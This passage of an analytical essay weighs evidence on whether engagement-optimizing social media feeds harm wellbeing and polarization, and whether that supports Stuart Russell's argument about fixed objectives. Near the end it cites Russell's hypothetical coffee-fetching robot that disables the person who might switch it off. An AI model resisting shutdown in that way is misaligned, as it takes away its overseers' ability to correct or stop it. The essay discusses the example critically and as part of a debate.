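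The 31% cannot be attributed to ranking, because the experiment did not vary the feed. Some of the excess probably comes from notifications, messages from friends and having a phone within reach. Researchers could give people on ranked and chronological feeds the same tool for setting limits, then see whether those on the ranked feed set stricter ones. The estimate also predates much of the growth of short videos, so it may be too low for today's apps.

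### Users who wish nobody had it

Heavy use can be a poor sign of benefit even when people have perfect self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that such people might use a platform they would prefer not to exist, because otherwise they would be the only ones without it.

Let B be a student's wellbeing when everyone uses TikTok, including them. Let L be their wellbeing when everyone else uses it and they are left out, and N their wellbeing when nobody uses it. Then

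value of using TikTok, given that others do = B − L

value of TikTok existing at all = B − N

Economists usually measure how much better off people are using a product than going without it while others use it, and treat that difference as the product's benefit. This is correct for most products, because someone who doesn't buy a toaster is no worse off when the neighbours do. But if being left out hurts, a student may rationally use TikTok even though she would be better off if nobody used it.

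The researchers measured these values in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much each would need if all participating students at their university were leaving too. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone including themselves to leave. Students knew the mass deactivation would go ahead if two thirds of their university signed up, and they put the chance of this happening for Instagram at about 45%.

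| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone (B − L) | $59 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others are leaving | $40 | $36 |
| Value of the platform existing (B − N) | −$28 | −$10 |
| Implied cost of being left out (N − L) | $87 | $57 |
| Users who would be better off without the platform | 64% | 48% |

Students without accounts would have paid even more for everyone to leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. When the researchers repeated the procedure with map apps, students still placed a large, positive value on the apps' existence, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies does not explain the results. Students who stayed on a platform they would rather live without most often said they did so for fear of missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the 2025 published version.

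College students may feel this pressure more than other people, and four weeks without a platform differs from a world in which it never existed. But the finding matters for interpreting the deactivation studies, because their participants quit while their friends stayed. They felt slightly better despite being left out, and might have gained more if everyone had quit.

A company that treats use as approval would wrongly conclude that these students approve of the platform, even though their tastes have not changed. It could also increase use either by making the platform more enjoyable, which raises B, or by making absence more painful, which lowers L, and it could not tell from engagement figures which had happened. However, the trap comes from having friends on the platform, so Instagram with a chronological feed might have it too.

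### Experiments that changed the feed

At least five experiments have changed what people saw in their feeds and measured wellbeing, and four of them found no lasting effect. Gauthier and colleagues found none from switching X's algorithm on or off, and Stray and colleagues found none from their alternative rankings. Hiding toxic posts in 2022 had no measurable effect either. Piccardi and colleagues found changes in anger and sadness, but only while people were scrolling. In the fifth, a later experiment on toxic posts, hiding them made symptoms of anxiety and depression worse.

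These results count against the idea that engagement ranking makes the average adult much unhappier. They say little about small effects. By a standard rule of thumb,

people needed in each group ≈ 16 / (effect in SD)²

Suppose ranking caused half of the 0.060 SD that people gained by quitting Facebook. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would take about 18,000 people in each group. The X experiment had about 600 people in each group to test switching the algorithm on and 1,900 to test switching it off, enough to detect effects of roughly 0.16 and 0.09 SD respectively. Adjusting for how people felt beforehand makes a study more sensitive, but the experiment could easily have missed even an effect as large as that of quitting Facebook altogether.

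Meta's chronological-feed experiments in 2020 came closer to the necessary size, with more than 20,000 people on each platform, but their main published results were about politics. None of the five experiments that measured wellbeing studied teenagers or changed the ranking on TikTok or Instagram, the apps that cause the most concern.

### Teenagers and Australia's ban

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* that smartphones and social media caused the rise in mental illness among young people in the 2010s. Ferguson (2026) replies in *The Kids Are All Right Online* that Haidt's argument relies on graphs of two things rising together. He argues that such graphs often cover only a few convenient years, and that trends in mental health rise and fall without a clearly known cause.

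Ferguson is right that the graphs cannot establish a cause, but Haidt's side can also cite the college study and the deactivation experiments. The dispute persists partly because the large deactivation experiments included only adults. Most other research is correlational, and one review of the field included 226 such studies. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to their own participants, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions, so many more correlational studies would not settle much.

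The same team compared the effect of quitting Instagram on people aged 18 to 24 with the decline in that age group's mental health between 2008 and 2022, which was 0.37 SD on a similar measure. The improvement from quitting for five extra weeks was about 17% as large as the decline. This comparison doesn't measure how much of the decline Instagram caused, because a generation growing up with Instagram is very different from one person leaving it for a few weeks.

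Australia's social media ban may not yet offer a better test, because most under-16s in one study kept using the platforms. Since December 2025, platforms including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a University of Newcastle study that surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the ban and three months after it began. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% of adolescents reported using a fake account, and up to 29% used someone else's. Daily use was stable among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16.

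The published findings on Australia's social media ban for children are about use, not wellbeing. *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* (Geraghty and Goldstein, 2026) discusses a Stanford report on the ban's first three months, but the law's effects may take years to appear.

According to the subtitle of Ferguson's article, the ban "didn't work". That is a fair judgement of enforcement in those first months, but a ban that most teenagers evade can't show whether social media harms them. If 15% of under-16s quit and each improved by 0.111 SD, the largest effect in the 2020 experiment, the age group's average would rise by less than 0.02 SD. A survey would need about 55,000 people in each group to detect that.

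The ban may also do more good for children who have not yet joined than for those who already have accounts. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports research suggesting that parents, schools and the age of first use may matter as much as restricting access. Those influences are hard to separate, since parents who delay social media may protect their children in other ways. Even if everyone obeyed the ban, we would learn only about the effect of access to social media as a whole, and still not know whether changing how posts are ranked would have been enough.

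### What Meta found

Court filings by American school districts, made public in November 2025, describe Project Mercury, a deactivation study that Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. According to the filings, some staff believed the effects were causal, while the company held that negative press coverage had influenced participants' answers.

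That objection is reasonable, because people who know they have quit may report the benefits they expect. The academics who worked with Meta that autumn reduced this problem by having the control group quit for a week too, and they still found a small improvement. Project Mercury's finding is therefore not very surprising, and the project is damaging mainly because it shows how Meta handled unwelcome results. It also tested the effect of using Facebook, not the effect of the ranking formula.

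### Courts and regulators

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Campaigners also celebrated a verdict in New Mexico the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The companies asked the judge to set the Los Angeles verdict aside or grant a new trial (MyNewsLA, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026), but the judge refused to overturn the $6 million award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). In July Meta appealed, disputing the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

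A civil jury decides whether a claim about one person is more likely true than not. It cannot observe how the plaintiff would have grown up without Instagram, and it hears from experts chosen by each side. Its verdict is therefore weak evidence about the average user. But the small average effects in the experiments do not refute the verdict. If quitting Facebook improved the wellbeing of 3% of people by 2 SD, a very large change, and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would be 0.06 SD, the same as in the 2020 experiment. The plaintiff could be one of the 3%. The case also concerned addictive design as a whole, so the verdict doesn't show how much ranking contributed.

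The European Commission has gone further towards blaming the recommender itself. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms, partly because an endless supply of new videos could put users on "autopilot". A fine could reach 6% of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance met its reported target of $186 billion for 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

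In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram. It objected to their infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

On November 6, the European Commission made a second preliminary finding against TikTok, about how the "For You" feed chooses videos. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls this a rabbit hole, although it is closer to a filter bubble. A myopic recommender could easily produce it, since someone who watched one sad video to the end will probably watch another.

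These findings are preliminary, so the companies can still contest them before any final decision. The November finding also concerns whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks of its feed, and a company can fail to do that even if nobody has measured how much harm the feed did. Pecher and colleagues' audit found heavy repetition on TikTok for US politics and very little for vaccines, so the repetition also needs checking topic by topic. To test whether repetition makes people unhappy, TikTok could randomly assign adult users to either the regular feed or one that limits how many videos on such themes appear in a row, then ask both groups some months later how they feel.

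## Does changing the objective reduce the harm?

If ranking by engagement does harm, ranking by a better measure should do less. The most thorough independent test of this is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the browser-extension experiment with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Jonathan Stray, who led it, works at CHAI, Russell's research centre.

Stray and colleagues held a contest for new ranking algorithms, with academics as judges, and chose three entries. They added two of their own, built on Perspective, a set of classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit that score the tone of a text. Jigsaw paid for part of the work on those two.

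### Five replacements for engagement

The ranker called Uprank Bridging sorted posts and comments by the average of six Perspective scores: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. A variant, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracted points for hostile language:

score = B − ½P − ½T

B is the average of the six scores above. P is the average of the scores for divisive persuasion, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and T is the average for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. As an invented example, a reply that explains a tax law well but calls the other party idiots might have a B of 0.5, a P of 0.2 and a T of 0.6. Uprank Bridging gives this reply 0.5 and ranks it above a bland, friendly post with a B of 0.3, while the variant gives it 0.1 and ranks it below that post.

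Diverse Approval used bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. X chooses Community Notes, the corrections that users write for misleading posts, in a similar way. The ranker replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model expected both parties to find valuable, interesting and engaging. The model rated each post from 1 to 5 on behalf of an average Republican and an average Democrat, and the lower rating counted:

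bridging score = min(Republican rating, Democrat rating)

A post rated 5 and 1 has the same average as one rated 3 and 3, but its bridging score is 1, below the ranker's minimum of 3.

Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict common beliefs about each party, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat. Add News kept the existing posts and added posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, on topics already in the user's feed. The added posts made up no more than 15% of the feed.

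None of these formulas counted predicted likes or replies. But the extension rearranged only about the first 50 posts that each platform sent, and the platform had already used its own formula to select them. The experiment therefore only partly replaced the engagement objective.

### What the rankers changed

In the table, an asterisk marks effects that are significant at the 5% level. Time is in minutes a day:

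| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 SD | −0.025 SD | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 SD* | −0.016 SD | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 SD | −0.064 SD* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.044 SD* | −0.068 SD* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 SD | −0.010 SD | +0.06 | −0.51* |

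Across all five rankers, the thermometer gap fell by 1.5 degrees and the polarization index fell by 0.027 SD. The fall in the thermometer gap is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 3 degrees to no change. About half of that fall seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which is a less attractive way to reduce polarization than feeling warmer towards the other party.

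People also became slightly more trusting of others in general. Wellbeing, empathy for the other party, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change measurably. The wellbeing estimate rules out an improvement of more than about 0.034 SD, which is smaller than the gain from quitting Facebook in 2020.

Participants' reported experience of the platforms worsened by 0.038 SD. This measure covered whether, in the past two weeks, they had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection with others, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. Reliable news and posts that contradict a person's beliefs are often unpleasant. The variant that demoted hostile posts reduced polarization about as much as Add News did, without a significant decline in reported experience.

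Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32. The average participant spent only three minutes a day on X in a desktop browser, so the increase there was roughly a tenth. Stray and colleagues conclude that a healthier feed doesn't have to reduce engagement with a platform.

That conclusion depends on the ranker. The paper presents these time figures as the effect of all five rankers, but they nearly match its separate figures for the two Perspective rankers combined. A plain average of the five gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X, and Diverse Approval cut time there by half a minute. More time also doesn't necessarily mean a better feed, because people might scroll further to find posts they used to see at the top. But participants with the Perspective rankers also liked, shared and otherwise engaged more on X, which counts against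 that explanation.

### How far to trust a small effect

Stray and colleagues planned in advance to pool the rankers, so they did not pick the combination that looked best. Pooling makes small effects easier to detect, but the result is an average over five quite different feeds rather than the effect of any single feed a platform would deploy. The data also don't support the conclusion that two rankers worked and three failed. If every ranker truly lowered polarization by 0.027 SD, each would have about a one in three chance of reaching significance, so we would expect about two of the five to reach it, as happened here.

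In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford suggests that the platforms' own algorithms tend to polarize people and that most alternatives would be an improvement, because all five estimates point the same way. But the five estimates share one control group, so if that group became more polarized by chance, every ranker would appear to reduce polarization. The team had also designed four of the five rankers to reduce polarization, so they don't represent alternatives in general. In the Meta experiments of 2020, a chronological feed and a feed without reshares did not reduce polarization.

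The polarization result may be due to chance. The team registered ten main outcomes, and with ten independent tests and no real effects, the probability of at least one false positive is about 40%. By a rough calculation from the published figures, chance alone would produce a polarization effect this large about one time in 40. A strict correction for ten outcomes would lower the threshold to one in 200, which the fall in polarization does not meet, though the decline in reported experience does. That threshold may be too strict for the outcome the experiment was mainly about, and Piccardi and colleagues' result on X makes a real effect more plausible.

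Dropout probably did not create the effect, but it limits the people the result applies to. More than 250,000 people began the screening survey, and the final sample consists of the few who used these sites on a desktop computer and kept an unfamiliar extension for at least a week. About 62% of them were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

The survey results also cover less than six months. The Perspective rankers started in early September 2024. The others started in October and did not reach Facebook until October 21, about a week before the pre-election survey opened. The last survey came in mid-January, after participants had used their new feeds for three to four and a half months. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding" in its summary for general readers, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.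 The effects may last as long as the ranking does, but the surveys did not test whether they outlast it. The published estimate averages the two follow-up surveys, so it does not show whether the effects grew between them.

The same rankers might have a larger effect if a platform adopted them. Friends' feeds and creators' incentives would change too, and the rankers could reach feeds on phones, which the extension could not change. Just over half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of only about 8.5 active minutes a day on the three sites. How much larger the effect would be is unknown, and creators would find some formulas easy to exploit. For example, the team dropped a Perspective classifier for "nuance" after finding that it mostly detected long comments, so if X had ranked by it, people would soon have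 learned to write longer posts.

### YouTube's changes of measure

In March 2012, YouTube changed its measure from clicks to watch time across the whole platform, and creators could respond. Cristos Goodrow, who helped build the recommender, told BusinessWorld that views fell by almost 20% in a day. Watch time later rose, and most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles began to disappear.

Watch time was also a flawed objective, because it counted an hour that a viewer regretted as much as an hour they valued. Some viewers stayed with a video only because they were waiting for a payoff that never came. In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months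 it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group, so the watch-time formula had been promoting videos that reduced watch time in the long run.

YouTube also began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. According to its 2021 account of the system, it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Few people answer, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. These surveys can miss false claims. In YouTube's example, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the earth is flat. For news and science, YouTube therefore has people rate the accuracy and authority of videos, trains classifiers on their ratings, and gives the classifiers' scores priority over the other measures.

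YouTube now says on a help page that it aims to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said that no single metric was a good indicator of value, and that their weights differ between people and for the same person at different times. PPC Land points out that he gave no supporting data and that a YouTube employee interviewed him.

YouTube's 2012 switch to watch time is good evidence that a new objective can correct a particular fault, but much weaker evidence that YouTube became less harmful overall. YouTube has published no comparison group for the switch, and critics' most serious complaints about radicalization concern the years after it.

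### What platform staff report

Cunningham and colleagues wrote their paper after the industry workshop on ranking and published a revised version in 2025. The paper combines what participants reported with leaked and published results. Much of the evidence comes from holdout tests, in which a company keeps a random group of users on an older or simpler version of the feed for months or years.

These tests confirm that engagement ranking benefits the companies. Several platforms reported that users with a mostly chronological feed spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, even after years. On Twitter, such users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But ranking for engagement alone was not the best way to retain users. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. Those users were seeing about 0.4%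 more posts after a month, but were less active than everyone else after two years.

Companies usually test a change for only one or two weeks before launching it. A test that short would have favoured clickbait on Facebook and tabloid videos on YouTube, although both seem to have driven users away in the end. In these cases, a company that wanted to keep its users and users who wanted fewer junk posts had compatible goals, and the mistake was relying on a short test. Trying to keep users may not reduce other harms, because people can stay loyal to a feed that makes them angry.

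Surveys are harder to use than quality ratings. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop ranked content partly by predicted survey answers, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for the gains in retention that some reported. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time" when ranking political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

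Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video app, asks some viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those lead to an answer. That is at most one answer per 10,000 views, so a model has to predict the rest. The question appears only after seven seconds or half of the video, so people who swipe away at once don't see it.

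Such models are not very accurate. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Since the models learn largely from behaviour, a feed ranked by "satisfaction" may still be ranked mostly by clicks and viewing habits.

The wording of a survey also gives the company much control over the result. People answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. Staff can test questions until the answers agree with a quality measure they already have, then present the decision as what users asked for.

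Even successful changes rarely affect broad outcomes much. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move wellbeing or polarization by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months, so the Challenge's 0.027 SD is an ordinary result. Specific complaints, such as unwanted contact from strangers, are easier to reduce.

### Does a better proxy solve the problem?

If Russell is right, changing the objective does not reduce the harm, because valued watch time is still a fixed objective and will fail wherever it differs from what people want. Ranking by stated preference has the same limit, as the echo chamber in the Twitter audit suggested. So does penalized RL, because someone must decide in advance which changes in users are acceptable. The Challenge's rankers also replaced one fixed objective with another.

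YouTube's record fits this argument, since each new measure left a fault that the company then had to find and correct. But the faults were not equally bad. The switch to watch time helped viewers who wanted tennis but had been getting videos with misleading thumbnails. A better proxy can do real good for years, especially if staff keep looking for the cases where it fails. The danger depends on how long they take to find and fix those cases, and how much damage happens meanwhile. YouTube used watch time for about three years before it acted on tabloid videos, and for seven before it demoted conspiracy theories in 2019.

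A better proxy also doesn't settle what a feed should aim for. Add News lowered polarization by 0.044 SD and worsened people's experience by 0.068 SD. No measurement can show whether that is a good trade, because the answer depends on how much lower polarization matters to people who would enjoy their feeds less. Ranking posts to change political attitudes raises a question of consent, even if most people would welcome the change. A company that can make users warmer towards the other party could use similar methods for a purpose they would reject.

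### Leaving the objective open

User controls let people correct the software themselves. YouTube viewers can mark a video "not interested", block recommendations from a channel, or turn off their watch history. On most platforms, only a few percent of users use such controls, apart from following accounts. Defaults have a much larger effect. When Instagram users had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did, but when Instagram hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. The low opt-in rate doesn't show that the other 99% wanted to see the counts.

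Controls can still help people who don't use them. Facebook trained a model on dislikes and on clicks of the "X" that removes a post, then used its predictions in ranking. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%, and people rated posts as slightly more worth their time. But a company can also remove such controls, as YouTube did in June 2026 when it replaced the dislike button on Shorts with a heart.

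Most controls only give a fixed formula better data. Letting users choose the formula would go further. Several members of the Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let people on Bluesky and related apps pick or create their own feeds. Participants in the industry workshop also suggested that people could tell an AI assistant in ordinary words what they want to see, but doubted that many would, since few people use the existing buttons.

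Another approach is to ask people to reflect before they answer. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a collaboration between Meta and outside researchers in which Facebook's ranking would respond to feedback from consenting users over several months. That gives people time to notice how a feed affects them, which a one-tap survey about a single video does not. For choices that affect everyone, such as the trade-off in Add News, a company could ask a representative panel of users to deliberate on the evidence. The panel's decision would still have to be translated into weights, so the panel would need to meet again as the results came in. The company would also have to be bound by decisions that cost it money.

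Long holdout tests need no effort from users, and they have already caught mistakes that short tests missed. Their weakness is the outcome they measure. For example, Twitter's chronological group could show that ranking kept people on the site, but not whether they were glad they stayed.

A company could leave more of that judgement to users. At the end of a year-long holdout, people in both groups would try the other group's feed for a month and then choose which one to keep. Each group might prefer the feed it was used to, which could mean the feeds had changed what people want. If most people in both groups chose the same feed, that would be a better reason to adopt it than any engagement figure.

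## Is the fixed objective to blame, or the companies, the users and the network?

YouTube and Facebook reduced some harms by changing what their feeds maximized, so the old measures must have caused part of the damage. Russell's thesis goes much further, because it covers any machine with a fixed, incomplete objective, and the most capable machines above all. Social media supports this thesis only if a badly specified objective caused the harm, and there are at least four other explanations:

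| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A fixed, incomplete objective (Russell) | With the same company and users, a different measure does different harm, and stronger optimization does more |
| Companies knowingly chose a profitable measure | Staff know about the harm and fix it only when the fix is cheap |
| Users demand the content | People find just as much of it without ranking |
| Networks divide people by themselves | Platforms without ranking have the same clusters, stars and loud extremes |
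| The objective was never fixed | Staff correct each harm soon after they discover it |

Several of these could be partly true at once.

### A mistake or a choice?

Perhaps nobody specified the objective wrongly. Companies wanted money, engagement brings in money, and the software maximized engagement. The harm would then be like pollution from a factory that works as its owners intended.

Some of the evidence points to the companies. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan describes a model that Facebook trained on user surveys to recognize posts that were "bad for the world". Posts that reached more people were more likely to be of this kind. When Facebook first used the model to demote such posts, objectionable posts became rarer but people opened the app less often, so the company switched to a weaker version.

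Other failures hurt the companies too. Facebook found that showing more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Clickbait on Facebook and tabloid videos on YouTube also seem to have eventually driven users away. Even a company that cared only about profit would not have wanted these results, so the measure was wrong by the company's own standard.

Narayanan thinks profit is only part of the reason companies have not done more, because their tests cannot detect some harms. If a new ranking makes national politics nastier, it also affects people who still have the old ranking, because they live in the same country. Both groups are then equally likely to quit in disgust, and an A/B test shows no difference. Engineers also tend to avoid deciding which kinds of content should do well, and rely on data to learn what users want. As a result, they apply the same optimization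 to jokes, news and health advice. A company could make this mistake about what engagement measures without being greedy.

### What users contribute

The YouTube studies showed that some users look for hostile or extreme posts and find them with little help from the recommender. But user demand doesn't explain everything, because Facebook's users saw less misinformation after the company stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking formula.

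Narayanan thinks it is a mistake to blame either the users or the algorithm alone, because most of these effects come from the two together. In an invented example, a quarrelsome group's chronological feed is 10% hostile, and ranking by engagement raises this to 15%. In a calm group, the same ranking raises the hostile share from 2% to 3%. Ranking adds five percentage points in one group and one in the other, so the amount of hostility it adds depends on the group.

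Users' appetites are also part of Russell's account, because a machine that maximizes clicks can only exploit what people will click on. The argument that feeds give people what they want would be stronger if people endorsed what they were shown. In the Twitter audit, users slightly endorsed the feed as a whole, but not its political posts.

### A network of simulated users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a very simple imitation of Twitter to see whether the same problems would appear. Language models played the 500 users, each with a description of a person based on someone's answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

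Three familiar patterns appeared. Among follows where both users were Democrats or Republicans, only about 8% crossed party lines. The most popular tenth of users had at least three quarters of all followers. Strong partisans had slightly more followers than moderates, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. But half of each user's ten-post feed came from accounts the user did not follow, and the software favoured posts with many reposts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. One of their six variations is a better test, because it showed strangers' posts newest first. In the table, inequality is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number and approaches 1 if one user or post has everything:

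| | Popular posts favoured | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the most popular user | 203 | 56 |
| Inequality of followers | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality of reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Partisan clusters | Strong | No weaker |
| Advantage of strong partisans | Slight | Larger |

In this simulation, ranking created much of the concentration of attention but not the partisan clusters. Larooij and Törnberg attribute the clusters to reposting. Users repost what provokes them, and their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, so provocative posts shape whom users follow. Showing more posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning raised the share of cross-party follows to about 13% and weakened the partisans' advantage, but it also concentrated attention slightly more.

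### How far to trust simulated users

Törnberg later helped show that some of these results depend on how the simulated users are described. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) reused the platform and changed only those descriptions. The originals contained sentences such as "You are a strong Democrat", along with the user's past vote and lists of people and groups the user loved or hated. With these descriptions, almost no follows crossed party lines. When the researchers removed the partisan sentences but kept the users' ideology and views on the country's biggest problems, the share of follows that crossed party lines approached 21.5%, the figure for American state legislators on Twitter. Strong partisans' advantage in reposts also weakened.

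Michailidis and colleagues suggest the problem is salience. A survey makes people take a position on every question, even ones they rarely think about, and a language model may treat each answer as an instruction to follow all the time. None of the versions of the descriptions matched all the real-world figures, so researchers cannot just pick the right one. The partisan clusters and the advantage of extreme users may therefore result as much from the wording of the descriptions as from the network.

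Even formatting can change a simulation's results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* reports an experiment in which language models played a repeated game of cooperation. Changing the format of a player's description, but not its meaning, changed the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points in one model, while the same change made a difference of one point in another.

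Simulated users do better on simpler questions. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, added news to the feeds of 13,835 simulated Twitter users. Two extra news posts in a feed of 40 raised news's share of their engagement from 1.1% to 7.6%, and four raised it to 12.0%. A field experiment with real people had found an effect in the same direction, and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. But the field experiment measured how much news people watched, while the simulation measured likes and reposts. We would also expect people who see more news to engage with more of it, so the result is little evidence that simulated users can predict whether a society will split into camps.

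Evidence from real people supports a more modest version of the network explanation, that networks can sort people and reward rudeness without ranking. Meta's chronological feed in 2020 only slightly reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources, so most of that sorting came from the friends, pages and groups that users had chosen. Rude congressional tweets had an advantage before Twitter ranked its feed. But the network explanation doesn't explain why changing one weight on Facebook reduced misinformation.

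### LeCun and Russell on Facebook

Staff often revise their formulas, but the objective is still fixed in the sense that the software cannot change it. Whether that is dangerous depends on how well people correct the objective.

Russell and Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who then worked at Facebook, argued about this in the comments on a Facebook post. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* dates the exchange to the end of September 2019, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces it at length.

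LeCun thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding more later. He compared Russell's worry to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. Societies already use laws to correct the aims of people and companies, he said, and machines should be easier to correct because engineers can edit their objectives directly. As an example, he said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and time spent in the app about two years earlier. It had also limited clickbait and begun to favour content shared by friends.

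Russell replied that this "makes my point for me". He said Facebook had dropped those measures because they were wrong, but only after building them into a system that reached billions of people for hours a day. He assumed that whatever replaced them was a fixed objective too. LeCun found the story unremarkable. Nobody can foresee every side effect, he argued, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when problems appear. By the end, LeCun thought they disagreed mainly about the risk that someone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

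LeCun was right that Facebook could replace a bad measure, but his example, the "meaningful social interactions" formula that favoured friends' posts, was a poor one. Five months before the debate, Facebook's own researchers had reported that political parties blamed the formula for their own nastier posts, and the company was still testing corrections more than two years after that report.

The corrections could also cause new problems. According to Narayanan, in 2020 Facebook cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 times that of a like but left the weight on comments high. He suspects this gave an advantage to posts designed to start arguments, though no public evidence settles whether it did.

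So there were ways to correct the feed, but they took years to work. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, raised the concern in the debate that as systems become more powerful, a bad objective does more harm and leaves less time to react. Two years is a long time to take to correct a feed, and it would be far too long for a system that could do irreversible damage in a week.

Feeds provide no evidence, however, for the part of Russell's argument that LeCun most disputed. Russell described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and therefore disables the person who might switch it off. Facebook's ranking software did not interfere with the engineers who changed its weights, and when corrections were slow, people had delayed them.

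### Is the company the real maximizer?

Russell answered this as well, arguing that Facebook's software operates inside a corporation that maximizes another fixed objective, profit, "which means we cannot switch it off". He made the same argument about fossil-fuel companies and climate change. If he is right, a company that keeps a harmful metric because it is profitable is itself an example of his thesis.

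This reply could be used to explain any decision a company makes, in which case no decision could count against Russell. If Facebook drops a measure, the measure was wrong. If Facebook keeps it, the company is maximizing profit. If Facebook accepts a loss to reduce harm, it must be protecting its reputation, and so its future profit.

The reply can be tested if it specifies the objective in advance and rules out some outcome. It could predict, for example, that a company will reject any change that lowers engagement over a year, however much harm the change prevents, unless regulators or bad publicity force it to act. Facebook's known decisions roughly fit this prediction. It set the weight on angry reactions to zero, which did not reduce activity, but Zuckerberg would not extend the change to reshares if it meant a significant loss of interactions. The "bad for the world" model is harder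 to classify. Facebook accepted some loss if even the weaker version reduced app opens, but Narayanan does not report whether that version did.

These are only a few decisions, mostly known from documents that a critic of the company leaked. A fair test would use every ranking change that a company considered over several years. It would check whether the company launched the less harmful changes more often among those with the same effect on engagement, and whether it ever accepted a lasting loss to prevent harm. A regulator with access to internal records could run this test.

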